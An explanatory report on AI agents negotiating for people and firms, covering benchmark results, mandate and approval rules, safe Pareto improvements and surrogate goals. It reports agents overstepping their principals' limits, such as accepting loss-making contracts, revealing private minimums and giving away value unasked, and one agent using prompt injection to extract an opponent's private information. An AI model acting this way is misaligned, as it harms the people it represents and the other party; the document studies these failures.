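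GPT-4.5 then scored each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 on two qualities. *Warmth* meant friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and *dominance* meant firmness and advocacy for one's own. Warm agents reached significantly more deals. When they agreed on a rental or employment contract, they earned fewer points than colder agents, but their higher deal rate more than made up for this. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but lost part of that advantage because their negotiations failed more often.

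For example, suppose a tough agent for the house seller gets $6,000 of the $10,000 surplus when it closes a deal, but closes one in only 70% of negotiations. It averages $4,200 per negotiation. A friendlier agent that gets $5,000 and closes 90% averages $4,500. The tough agent would average more than the friendlier one if it closed more than 75%.

The competition cannot show that warmth caused the extra deals, because participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote friendly instructions may also have written clearer ones. But warmth could plausibly have helped, since warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude in the transcripts, and both were associated with reaching a deal. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which were associated with impasses.

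Zhang and colleagues replaced the opposing agent with a program to find out whether a bad result was caused by the model being tested. In their test, TERMS-Bench, the program has a secret price limit, a level of urgency and a bargaining stance, and fixed rules use these to set its offers. A language model puts the program's moves into words but cannot change them. Each of 13 models bargained over a price 1,800 times, and no deal was possible in a third of these negotiations. The table shows some of the results.

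| | Deals reached when one was possible | Share of surplus when it reached a deal | Share of surplus overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |
| Program that concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 39% | 39% |
| Program that concedes 1% each time | 92.2% | 30% | 27% |

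Twelve of the 13 models reached at least 95% of the possible deals, so they differed mainly in the terms they got. Doubao almost never missed a deal but kept only about half the surplus. GLM-5.1 missed one deal in twenty, got the best terms in the rest, and finished almost level with Claude Opus 4.6.

GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, missed nearly half the available deals and got poor terms in the others, so its refusals brought it no benefit. The 1% program also missed more deals and got worse terms than the program that conceded 30% each time. One possible reason is that an agent whose own offers remain unacceptable to the other side can usually close a deal only by accepting the other side's offer.

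These deal rates are high partly because the opponent program in TERMS-Bench tends to move towards its own limit as the talks go on, so an agent that holds firm will often get a better price. An opponent that had irrevocably committed to its position would not move at all. In the supply-chain experiment below, pairs of language models agreed nearly as often, but their principals had set no limit other than avoiding a loss. Neither result is much evidence of how two agents would behave if their mandates each demanded 70 of the 100 points available.

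### Styles that do not fit the situation

Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to keep to one bargaining style, whereas a good negotiator concedes more when the other side has a strong alternative and less when it is desperate. They sorted the models into five types (anchor-and-hold, balanced, anchor-and-concede, accepter and refuser) by the path of their offers, how often they closed the deal rather than the opponent, and how much they earned. No model changed type, although the opposing program behaved in six different ways, from candid to adversarial.

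Friendly messages could still change how a model bargained, within its usual style. The program's messages gave honest hints about its stance in some versions of the test and were neutral in others. All 13 models got a smaller share of the surplus when they had the hints, which should have helped them. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and for nine models it was too large to put down to chance. Zhang and colleagues found that the models conceded too much in response to warm messages and reacted badly to pressure.

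This finding is evidence against the idea that delegation hardens a position because software has no feelings to appeal to. The effect was smaller for all eleven models that Zhang and colleagues retested with real products and Amazon price histories, perhaps because a reference price gave the models a firmer guide than tone.

Shah and colleagues also found that the strength of the models' position had little effect on how they negotiated. They had four small OpenAI models negotiate the house sale against copies of themselves, 100 times each, and compared the results with people's results in the same scenario.

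| | Median sale price | Seller's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

In a second set of negotiations, Shah and colleagues varied the parties' bargaining power. In one version the seller had strong demand and no need to hurry, and in another the buyer's growing family urgently needed a home and had no other leads. When the prompts left out the description of the house and the prices of similar houses, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions. With those details, its median rose to between $230,000 and $233,800. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six versions even with the details.

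Shah and colleagues interpret this as a fixation on the edge of the bargaining range, but the prompts for both the strong and the weak buyer gave $225,000 as the "target price". A buyer that held out for it was arguably doing what its principal wanted. The seller's behaviour is harder to defend, because it often went down to its minimum of $225,000 when its prompt gave $240,000 as the preferred price.

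These negotiations also show that a seller can look rigid and still give everything away. Shah and colleagues fitted each side's offers to an S-shaped curve:

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *y* is the offer on turn *x*, *b* is half the total distance the negotiator moves, *d* is the midpoint of that movement, *a* sets its pace and *c* sets its timing. The steepest part of the curve lasts 1.32/|*a*| turns. The paper's *concession-rigidity index* is the fraction of the negotiation outside this steepest part, or 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*) for a negotiation of *T* turns.

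The index measures how suddenly a negotiator concedes, not how far. In a six-turn negotiation, a seller with *a* = 1 makes most of its concessions within about 1.3 turns and scores 0.78. With *a* = 0.3, the concessions take 4.4 turns and the score is 0.27. GPT-4o-mini's sellers scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.72 of human sellers, even though their median price was their own minimum. An opponent who watched a seller hold its price and then suddenly drop to its minimum would reasonably conclude that it had been bluffing.

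Results from four small models are not enough to support Shah and colleagues' conclusion that better models do not negotiate better. In TERMS-Bench, the newer models did much better than GPT-4o-mini, which is evidence against that conclusion.

### The model, its maker and the instructions

A principal who wants a firmer agent could choose a more capable model, switch to another company's model or write tougher instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares all three in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

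In this experiment, a manufacturer sells goods to a retailer. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells in the shop for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be high or low. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Each model bargained with a copy of itself in the main set of negotiations, 98.9% of which ended in agreement.

More capable models achieved higher joint profits, from 91.0% of the maximum in the least capable tier to 98.9% in the most capable. The company that made the model predicted how that profit was split better than the model's capability did. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the retailer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models.

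The differences persisted when the companies' best models faced each other. Acting as the manufacturer, Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% of the profit and Qwen3-Max kept 27%. A firm that switched its sales agent from Gemini to Qwen could concede much more to its customers, even with the same mandate.

Capability did affect how two models from the same company split the profit. GPT-5.2 as the manufacturer left 35% of the profit to a retailer using the smaller GPT-5-mini. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini left 52% to GPT-5.2. As the manufacturer, GPT-5.2 also held out an average of 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini and earned $931, compared with GPT-5-mini's $680.

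The instructions had the most effect when they set an agent's *patience*, which the prompt expressed as a discount factor. A deal made one round later is worth 90% as much to a patient agent with a factor of 0.9, but only 40% as much to an impatient one with a factor of 0.4. In theory, a patient retailer facing an impatient manufacturer should get about 91% of the profit, and an impatient retailer facing a patient manufacturer about 13%. Retailers played by the models got 71% and 40%. These shares differed in the predicted direction but were much closer to an even split.

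The factors analysed in the main experiment together explained only 15% of the variation in the retailer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that 15%. Most of the differences between deals therefore had other causes.

According to the paper, a principal can give its agent a different level of patience from its own. A retailer that needs stock by Monday can tell its agent that there is no hurry. But in the experiment, both agents knew both discount factors. A real manufacturer would have only the agent's word that there was no hurry, as is usual when one side cannot see the other's mandate.

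Instructions about bargaining style seem to matter less than the model an agent runs on. In Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, some agents ran on the large model Opus and others on the smaller Haiku. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the average price was $18.63 when both sides used Opus and $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer. Sellers instructed to be aggressive got higher prices, but only because they asked for more at the start.

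The people represented by Haiku did not seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. They rated fairness at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people represented by Opus. A principal may therefore not realise that its agent concedes too easily unless it can compare the results with another agent's.

Anthropic tested the same question more systematically in Project Swap. Each participant brought a book and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then tried to trade the book for one they would enjoy. Anthropic re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

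Agents told to be tough and unsparing still did slightly better, according to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Financial Times report. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their person had ranked lower so that every agent could bring home a book. This was generous, but the person each agent represented bore the loss and might not have agreed to it.

Agents could also make concessions inadvertently. After the chat, an agent ranked 61% of pairs of books in the same order as its person did, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, rather than because they traded badly.

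These results are easier to reconcile if instructions matter most when they change a number, such as the opening price or the cost of waiting. An instruction like "negotiate hard" doesn't specify what the model should do, so the model's training may affect its behavior more than the wording does. Warm and dominant instructions did change the results in the MIT competition, but participants there spent days refining detailed instructions, which probably differed in much more than tone.

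### When an agent breaks its own limit

A mandate is useful as a commitment only if the agent obeys it. Both sides in the supply-chain experiment had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money, but one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations between models in the least capable tier, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

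Most of the bad contracts came from retailers that agreed to pay more than they could expect to earn. This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a retailer's demand is low, averaging 40 units with a standard deviation of 10, and it orders 40. If the manufacturer asks for $2,300, or $57.50 a unit, the deal looks profitable at a shop price of $60. But the retailer will have unsold stock whenever demand falls below 40 and nothing extra to sell when demand is higher. It will sell only about 36 units on average and earn about $2,160, so it should expect to lose about $140.

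GPT-4o-mini broke no important rules in its 1,800 TERMS-Bench negotiations, where its limit was a single number that it could compare with the price. The same model missed nearly half the deals in one experiment because it was too stubborn, and accepted losses in another because it conceded too much. The most likely explanation is that it could obey "pay no more than $2,160" but often failed to work out that figure. If so, an agent is more likely to keep to a limit when its principal has already calculated it.

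Newer models also break important rules. GLM-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-Plus each did so in between 1.3% and 2.1% of their TERMS-Bench negotiations. These violations include invalid moves and offers beyond the agent's own limit. GLM-5.1, which was among the firmest negotiators when a deal was possible, sometimes went past its limit when no deal was. It never closed one of these deals, but only because the program on the other side kept to its own limit. An opponent that noticed the mistake could have accepted at once. At GLM-5.1's rate of 1.33%, a retailer negotiating with 2,000 suppliers could expect about 27 serious violations.

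An agent can also keep to its limit but weaken its position by revealing it. In the house sale, sellers run by three of the four models often revealed their minimum price early, despite instructions to keep it private. A buyer who learns that the seller will take $225,000 has little reason to offer more. 凤凰网科技 describes one negotiation in the MIT research in which an agent tried to extract private information through *prompt injection*, slipping instructions into its messages to make the other agent disclose it.

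### Three reasons for standing still

Suppose a house seller's agent asks for $238,000 three times in a row, and the buyer, who could have paid $235,000, walks away. The seller reads the log and wants to know why the agent didn't lower its price. The agent may have hoped the buyer would concede, it may have been following a mandate that set the minimum at $238,000, or it may not have realised that a lower price would produce a deal.

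The log looks the same in all three cases, but the principal could rerun the negotiation and change one thing at a time. If the agent lowers its price once it learns that the buyer can pay only $235,000, it had not recognized that a deal was possible. If it lowers its price only after the principal lowers the minimum, it was following its mandate. If it still refuses after both changes, the principal could tell it that this is the last round. An agent that was holding out strategically should then accept $235,000, because waiting can no longer get it a better price.

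Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the first test. They calculated how well an ideal negotiator would do against their program, then gave the models different amounts of help. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the program's hidden limit, urgency and stance closed only 1% of the gap between its results and the ideal. Telling it the true values closed the whole gap. The model apparently lost money because it had to act without knowing the other side's limit, as any negotiator does.

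Giving GPT-4o-mini the true values hardly helped, and about 98% of its much larger gap remained. Its mandate allowed every deal in question, so neither missing information nor obedience to the mandate can explain most of its failures. The failures were not a successful strategy either, since a program that conceded 30% each time earned twice as much. This suggests that a model may also fail to concede because it does not turn the information it has into a sensible offer, even when it has all the information it needs.

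The house buyers that stuck to $225,000 may have been obeying the target in their prompts. Shah and colleagues could test this by removing the target and seeing whether the buyers still hold to that price. GPT-5.2's extra patience as a manufacturer looks more like strategy, because it earned more by waiting.

An agent's offers can also be misleading when it does concede. In the failed road-sharing negotiation between two copies of Gemma3-12B, the self-driving cars' agent kept reducing its claims, so its offers alone make it look too yielding, although the result alone would make both agents look too rigid. The human drivers' agent kept raising its private target, even though nobody had changed its instructions. It was probably responding to the other side's concessions by asking for more, so further concessions might not have made a deal more likely.

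### Reversals without a price

Most of these experiments had no audience, so an agent lost nothing beyond the concession itself when it reversed a stated position. The house seller's agent could call $238,000 final in one message and accept $230,000 in the next, and no later buyer would hear about it. The experiments therefore measure how readily agents concede, but not what they would lose by backing down in front of an audience.

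The competition at MIT came closest, because its organisers also scored the impression each agent left on its opponent. Other AI models gave the ratings, which correlated moderately with human ones (*r* = 0.58). But the ratings covered the whole negotiation, and an opponent may be pleased that the agent abandoned its "final" price, while the people it bargains with next would think less of it.

TERMS-Bench lets an agent make concessions but not withdraw them. A seller that has insisted on $235,000 can drop to $230,000 at any time, but it cannot then go back to $235,000. By contrast, a leader who has made a public threat finds it harder to back down than to hold firm.

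Agents in these studies may reach a deal almost every time partly because they can abandon a price they called final without later opponents finding out. Zhang and colleagues have built a version of their test that links negotiations, so that an agent carries its money and beliefs from one to the next. They could adapt it to tell each new opponent whether the agent had previously abandoned a final price, and make opponents hold out longer against agents that had. A model that adjusted to this would either stop calling its prices final or retreat from them less often. The second response would lower the deal rate, and the size of the drop would show how many of the current agreements depend on opponents not knowing about the agent's earlier retreats.

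## Mandates and approval rules that leave room to withdraw

A principal who writes an agent's mandate also decides how hard it will be to back down from what the agent says. Most of the rules that could make backing down easier seem to be untested, so the case for them rests mainly on bargaining theory.

In the earlier flour example, the bakery chain would pay up to $420 a tonne and the mill would accept as little as $410. Suppose the chain needs 1,000 tonnes and could buy them from another mill at $420. Its agent has declared a price of $412 and the mill's agent $418. If only one side gives way, it gains $2,000 and the other gains $8,000. If both give way, they settle at $415 and gain $5,000 each. If neither does, they gain nothing. This is the same game of chicken as the house sale, with the stakes doubled. Agents that randomize hold firm 60% of the time, 36% of the negotiations fail, and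 each firm gains $3,200 on average.

### Approval before a deal binds

A mandate can make every agreement provisional until a manager approves it. This protects the chain if its agent agrees to $425 by mistake or overlooks a delivery date, but it also means the mill can rely less on what the agent agrees to. If the mill agrees to $413 and the manager then refuses, the chain can ask for a lower price, knowing that the mill will accept $413. A mill that expects this will not offer its lowest price. The chain can reassure the mill by letting the manager reject a deal only because of a mistake, and only within a day.

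An approval rule does little to end an impasse, because there is no deal to approve. It helps if the agent can recommend a deal that it has no authority to sign ("I can't accept $415, but I'll put it to my manager"). The agent then stays within its mandate, and the chain can still retreat. However, the recommendation gives the mill good reason to think that the chain will pay more than $412.

### What people chose and what they earned

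Keeping a person in the decision can also change which offers get made. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people in groups of three. The players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, without knowing each other's values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, and the other two privately accepted or declined it.

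Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser recommended a move that the player could change, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate made the move itself, which the player could not veto. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn.

| | Players who would choose it for another game | Share of the possible gains that groups achieved |
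|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.0% | 54% |
| Coach | 15.2% | 56% |
| Delegate | 19.3% | 62% |
| No AI | 21.4% | 54% |

People preferred the adviser, but groups earned the most when they had access to the delegate. The delegate's advantage over no AI was significant by itself (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10), and the figure for no AI came from an earlier experiment. In simulations, groups of only these AI agents achieved about 60%. It would be surprising if groups that used the delegate for half their offers did better than that, so their 62% probably includes some luck.

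Zhu and colleagues think that players filtered out the adviser's best ideas. The delegate proposed large, lopsided trades that benefited both sides, but people tend to prefer even swaps. Players who asked the adviser for an offer sent it unchanged only 70.6% of the time. About half of the delegate's estimated benefit went to players who did not use it to make proposals, apparently because they received better offers.

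These results suggest that a manager who rewrites an agent's offers may make them worse. A manager who can only accept or reject them would do less damage. Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window", a period in which the user can stop a delegate's move, but they did not test one. Nobody in the game made threats or declared a final price, so a person might be more useful in a stalled negotiation.

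### Commitments that expire

An expiry date that everyone knows from the start gives an agent a face-saving exit that needs no excuse. An agent that says "our price is $412 until noon on Friday" can offer $415 that afternoon and still keep its word, but it would be backing down if it had said "accept $412 by noon on Friday or we'll buy elsewhere".

The chain gives up some bargaining power because the mill can wait. The mill would gain $2,000 by accepting $412 now and $5,000 by waiting for $415, so the commitment works only if the mill expects the delay to cost it more than $3,000 or doubts that the chain will raise its price. In exchange, if the two sides make incompatible commitments, the sale is delayed rather than lost.

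### Limits on threats

A mandate can forbid the agent from making threats that other suppliers can read. The chain then loses the pressure that audience costs would put on the mill, but the agent can't publicly commit it to a threat that no manager chose. A less strict rule would let the agent make vague statements in public but require a manager's approval for anything specific. Limits on threats also protect the other side. Colliander writes that Anthropic's talks with law firms concern how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other party's interests.

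The mandate can also require a pause before the agent carries out a threat, so that someone can catch a mistake. How much this weakens the threat depends on what the manager may do during the pause. Suppose the agent threatens to order from the other mill unless this one accepts $412. The mill gains $2,000 by accepting. If it refuses, it gains either $5,000, if the chain relents and settles at $415, or nothing, if the order goes ahead. It should accept if it thinks the order is more than 60% likely to go ahead.

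A pause that lets the manager cancel only mistaken orders weakens the chain's threat little. If 5% of orders are mistaken, the threat is still 95% credible and the mill gives way. But a pause that lets the manager reconsider can make the threat ineffective. If the order needs the manager's consent, the mill will expect the manager to prefer $415 to the other mill's $420, and it will refuse.

### When talks stall

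A mandate can also send stalled talks to the two firms' managers. Suppose the managers always settle at $415, but the delay and their time cost each firm money.

| | How often each agent holds firm | How often talks stall | Average gain for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps in | 60% | 36% | $3,200 |
| Managers settle at a cost of $4,000 to each firm | 75% | 56% | $2,750 |
| Managers settle at a cost of $1,000 to each firm | 100% | 100% | $4,000 |

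When the managers' help is expensive, both firms do worse than if nobody had stepped in. The help makes each stall less harmful, so the agents hold firm more often. When the help is cheap, the firms do better, but the agents never settle anything themselves.

A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar problem with commitments that AIs make themselves. A commitment race between two AIs can end in an impasse. To avoid this, each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if it clashes with the other's, but it might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more. That would give it a reason to commit unconditionally.

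The firms would do best if their agents bargained as though no manager would step in, and the managers then stepped in when talks stalled. Talks would still stall 36% of the time. In those cases each firm would gain $1,000 instead of nothing, even with the expensive managers, which would raise its average to $3,560.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this kind of change to the representatives' instructions a *safe Pareto improvement*. It leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played the original game. The principals don't need to predict who would have won or agree on what is fair.

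In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each sends a representative who can demand it or refrain. If both demand it with an army, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other 0. If both refrain, each gets 1.

The countries can improve on this by telling their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The representatives face the same choice as before and should make the same demands. But if they clash, no war follows and each country actually gets 1. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash in one game out of 16 on average. The new instructions raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1.

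The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option when another is better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed rival.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add a version with an outside investor. In the house sale from the first section, both sides hold firm 36% of the time and lose a joint gain of $5,000. They could agree that, whenever this happens, the buyer will pay $20,000, the seller will keep $15,000 and the investor will get the rest. Neither side gains from such a sale, so both have the same reasons to give way as before. An investor who expects to receive $5,000 with a probability of 36% would pay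 up to $1,800 in advance for this right. If the two sides share that payment equally, each side's average gain rises from $1,600 to $2,500, which is what they would get by always splitting the difference.

The scheme works only if selling the right does not change how the two sides bargain, so the investor must have no influence over them. The two sides also have to agree on the scheme. Several safe Pareto improvements may be available, and each side may insist on the one that suits it best. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that this disagreement tends to be harder to resolve when the sides can pay each other.

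### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement that one principal can set up alone. Suppose the mill threatens to spend $5,000 on advertisements attacking the chain's bread unless the chain pays an extra $10 a tonne, or $10,000 in total. The advertisements would cost the chain $40,000 in sales. The chain's agent gives in to such threats 40% of the time, and the mill always carries them out when the agent refuses.

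The chain now changes its agent so that if the mill threatens to burn $5,000 of the mill's own money, the agent responds exactly as it would to the threat of advertisements. The chain tells the mill about the change, and the mill threatens to burn the money instead of running the advertisements.

| | Threat of advertisements | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (40%) | Chain loses $10,000, mill gains $10,000 | Chain loses $10,000, mill gains $10,000 |
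| Agent refuses (60%) | Chain loses $40,000, mill loses $5,000 | Chain loses nothing, mill loses $5,000 |
| Average | Chain loses $28,000, mill gains $1,000 | Chain loses $4,000, mill gains $1,000 |

The mill does equally well with either threat, so the chain may have to give it a small reason to switch to the harmless one, for example by making the agent slightly more likely to give in to that threat. The surrogate goal removes the damage from threats that the mill carries out, but it doesn't stop extortion, and the chain still pays 40% of the time.

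Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* illustrates the idea with an agent that acquires a strong aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Such spheres rarely occur naturally, so the new goal of avoiding them would not distract the agent from its ordinary work. Baumann also suggests making larger spheres worse for the agent, so that a threatener who wants to apply more pressure can threaten a larger sphere instead of adding a threat against something the principal values.

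The other side must believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal, because a mill that thinks the agent is pretending will threaten the advertisements as before. The chain must also be unable to overrule its agent, since the harmless threat would be useless to the mill if a manager could say "let them burn it." A surrogate goal therefore conflicts with the approval rules that make other retreats easier.

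The chain must not become easier to exploit either. The mill might be sued for attacking a competitor's bread but not for burning its own money, so it might make more threats than before. Baumann recommends a surrogate goal that makes threats neither more nor less attractive, but notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this balance is hard to achieve because the parties usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

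The chain may also be tempted to exploit the arrangement by making its agent more stubborn, since refusing would no longer harm the chain. The mill would then have a reason to return to the real threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that an agent's demands should be the same as if the other side had not taken part, and suggests that the surrogate goal may have to come before any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal has a stake in whether the mill carries out its threats, so it has no reason to inflate its demands. Demands set earlier would come from an agent without that stake.

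### Tests in language-model agents

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In one version of this scenario, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours, and in another it threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost it. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

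They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a message contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite the message as an ordinary threat, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
- A variant of this procedure used a model with extra training in the rewriting step.
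- *Fine-tuning*, or further training on examples, taught a model to respond to surrogate threats directly.

In the three-step procedure, the model decides whether to give in without information that the threat is harmless. With that information, it might refuse more often, which would defeat the procedure's purpose.

Fine-tuning made the models respond most similarly to the two kinds of threat. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the single prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9, and the single prompt by more than 10 when the model could not reason before answering.

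The models tested are now very old. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and it refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step procedure worked in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some models never gave in to any threat until the prompt encouraged more varied behaviour, and strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The tests also included no threatener, so they show that a model can be made to respond as intended, but not that an opponent would believe it and switch to the harmless threat.

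### A mandate for buying flour

The bakery chain could give its agent the following mandate, backed by a hard limit of $420 a tonne.

1. Buy 1,000 tonnes of bread flour from the mill for delivery in March. Count freight and all other charges as part of the price.
2. You may agree to any price up to $420 a tonne. Keep this limit private. A deal becomes binding at noon on the next working day unless the purchasing manager rejects it because it contains a mistake or breaks this mandate.
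3. You may declare a price fixed for up to five working days. Always say when it expires, and never call a price final.
4. The only threat you may make is to buy from another mill, and only if we have a written offer from one. Make it privately.
5. Wait one working day after the deadline before you carry out the threat, and tell the manager and the mill that the wait has begun. Then place the order unless the manager has found a mistake or reached a deal with the mill.
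6. When your fixed price expires, decide once whether to give way or repeat it. If the two sides' prices still do not meet, stop and send the manager the full record. Make your decision as if a stall meant that we would get no flour from this mill.
7. Before the talks begin, show the mill rules 3 to 7 and ask whether its agent follows the same ones. The manager will take over stalled talks only if it does.

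Rules 6 and 7 borrow from *renegotiation*, a construction in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each side's program bargains as it would without renegotiation, but if their demands clash, the two switch to an outcome that is better for both.

Suppose the mill accepts these rules. On Monday, the chain's agent declares its price of $412 fixed until noon on Friday and privately says that it will order from another mill if the price is not accepted. The mill's agent declares $418 fixed until the same time. Neither agent changes its price before the deadline. When both prices expire, both agents decide to repeat them. The chain's agent announces that the one-day wait has begun, sends the manager the record and stops negotiating.

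The manager calls the mill's sales director, and on Monday morning they settle at $415. If the delay and the managers' time cost each firm $1,000, each gains $4,000. The chain has raised its price without breaking its word, because it had fixed $412 only until Friday. It has also dropped its threat, but no other supplier knows this, and the mill already knew from rule 5 that a deal would stop the order. If both agents follow rule 6 every time, about 36% of negotiations end this way and each firm gains $4,640 on average, compared with $4,000 if their agents waited for the managers.

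If the mill had rejected the rules, the manager would not have called, and at noon on Monday the agent would have ordered from the other mill at $420. The manager would be tempted to intervene and accept the first mill's $418 offer, which would save $2,000 on the whole order but teach that mill to wait for the manager next year.

The mill could also accept the rules and secretly tell its agent to hold firm every time. If the chain's agent expected this and treated a stall as a lost sale, it would do best to give way, leaving the chain with $2,000 and the mill with $8,000. The chain could not detect the deception from a single negotiation. After ten or twenty, it might notice that the mill's agent had never given way, whereas an agent following rule 6 would do so about 40% of the time.
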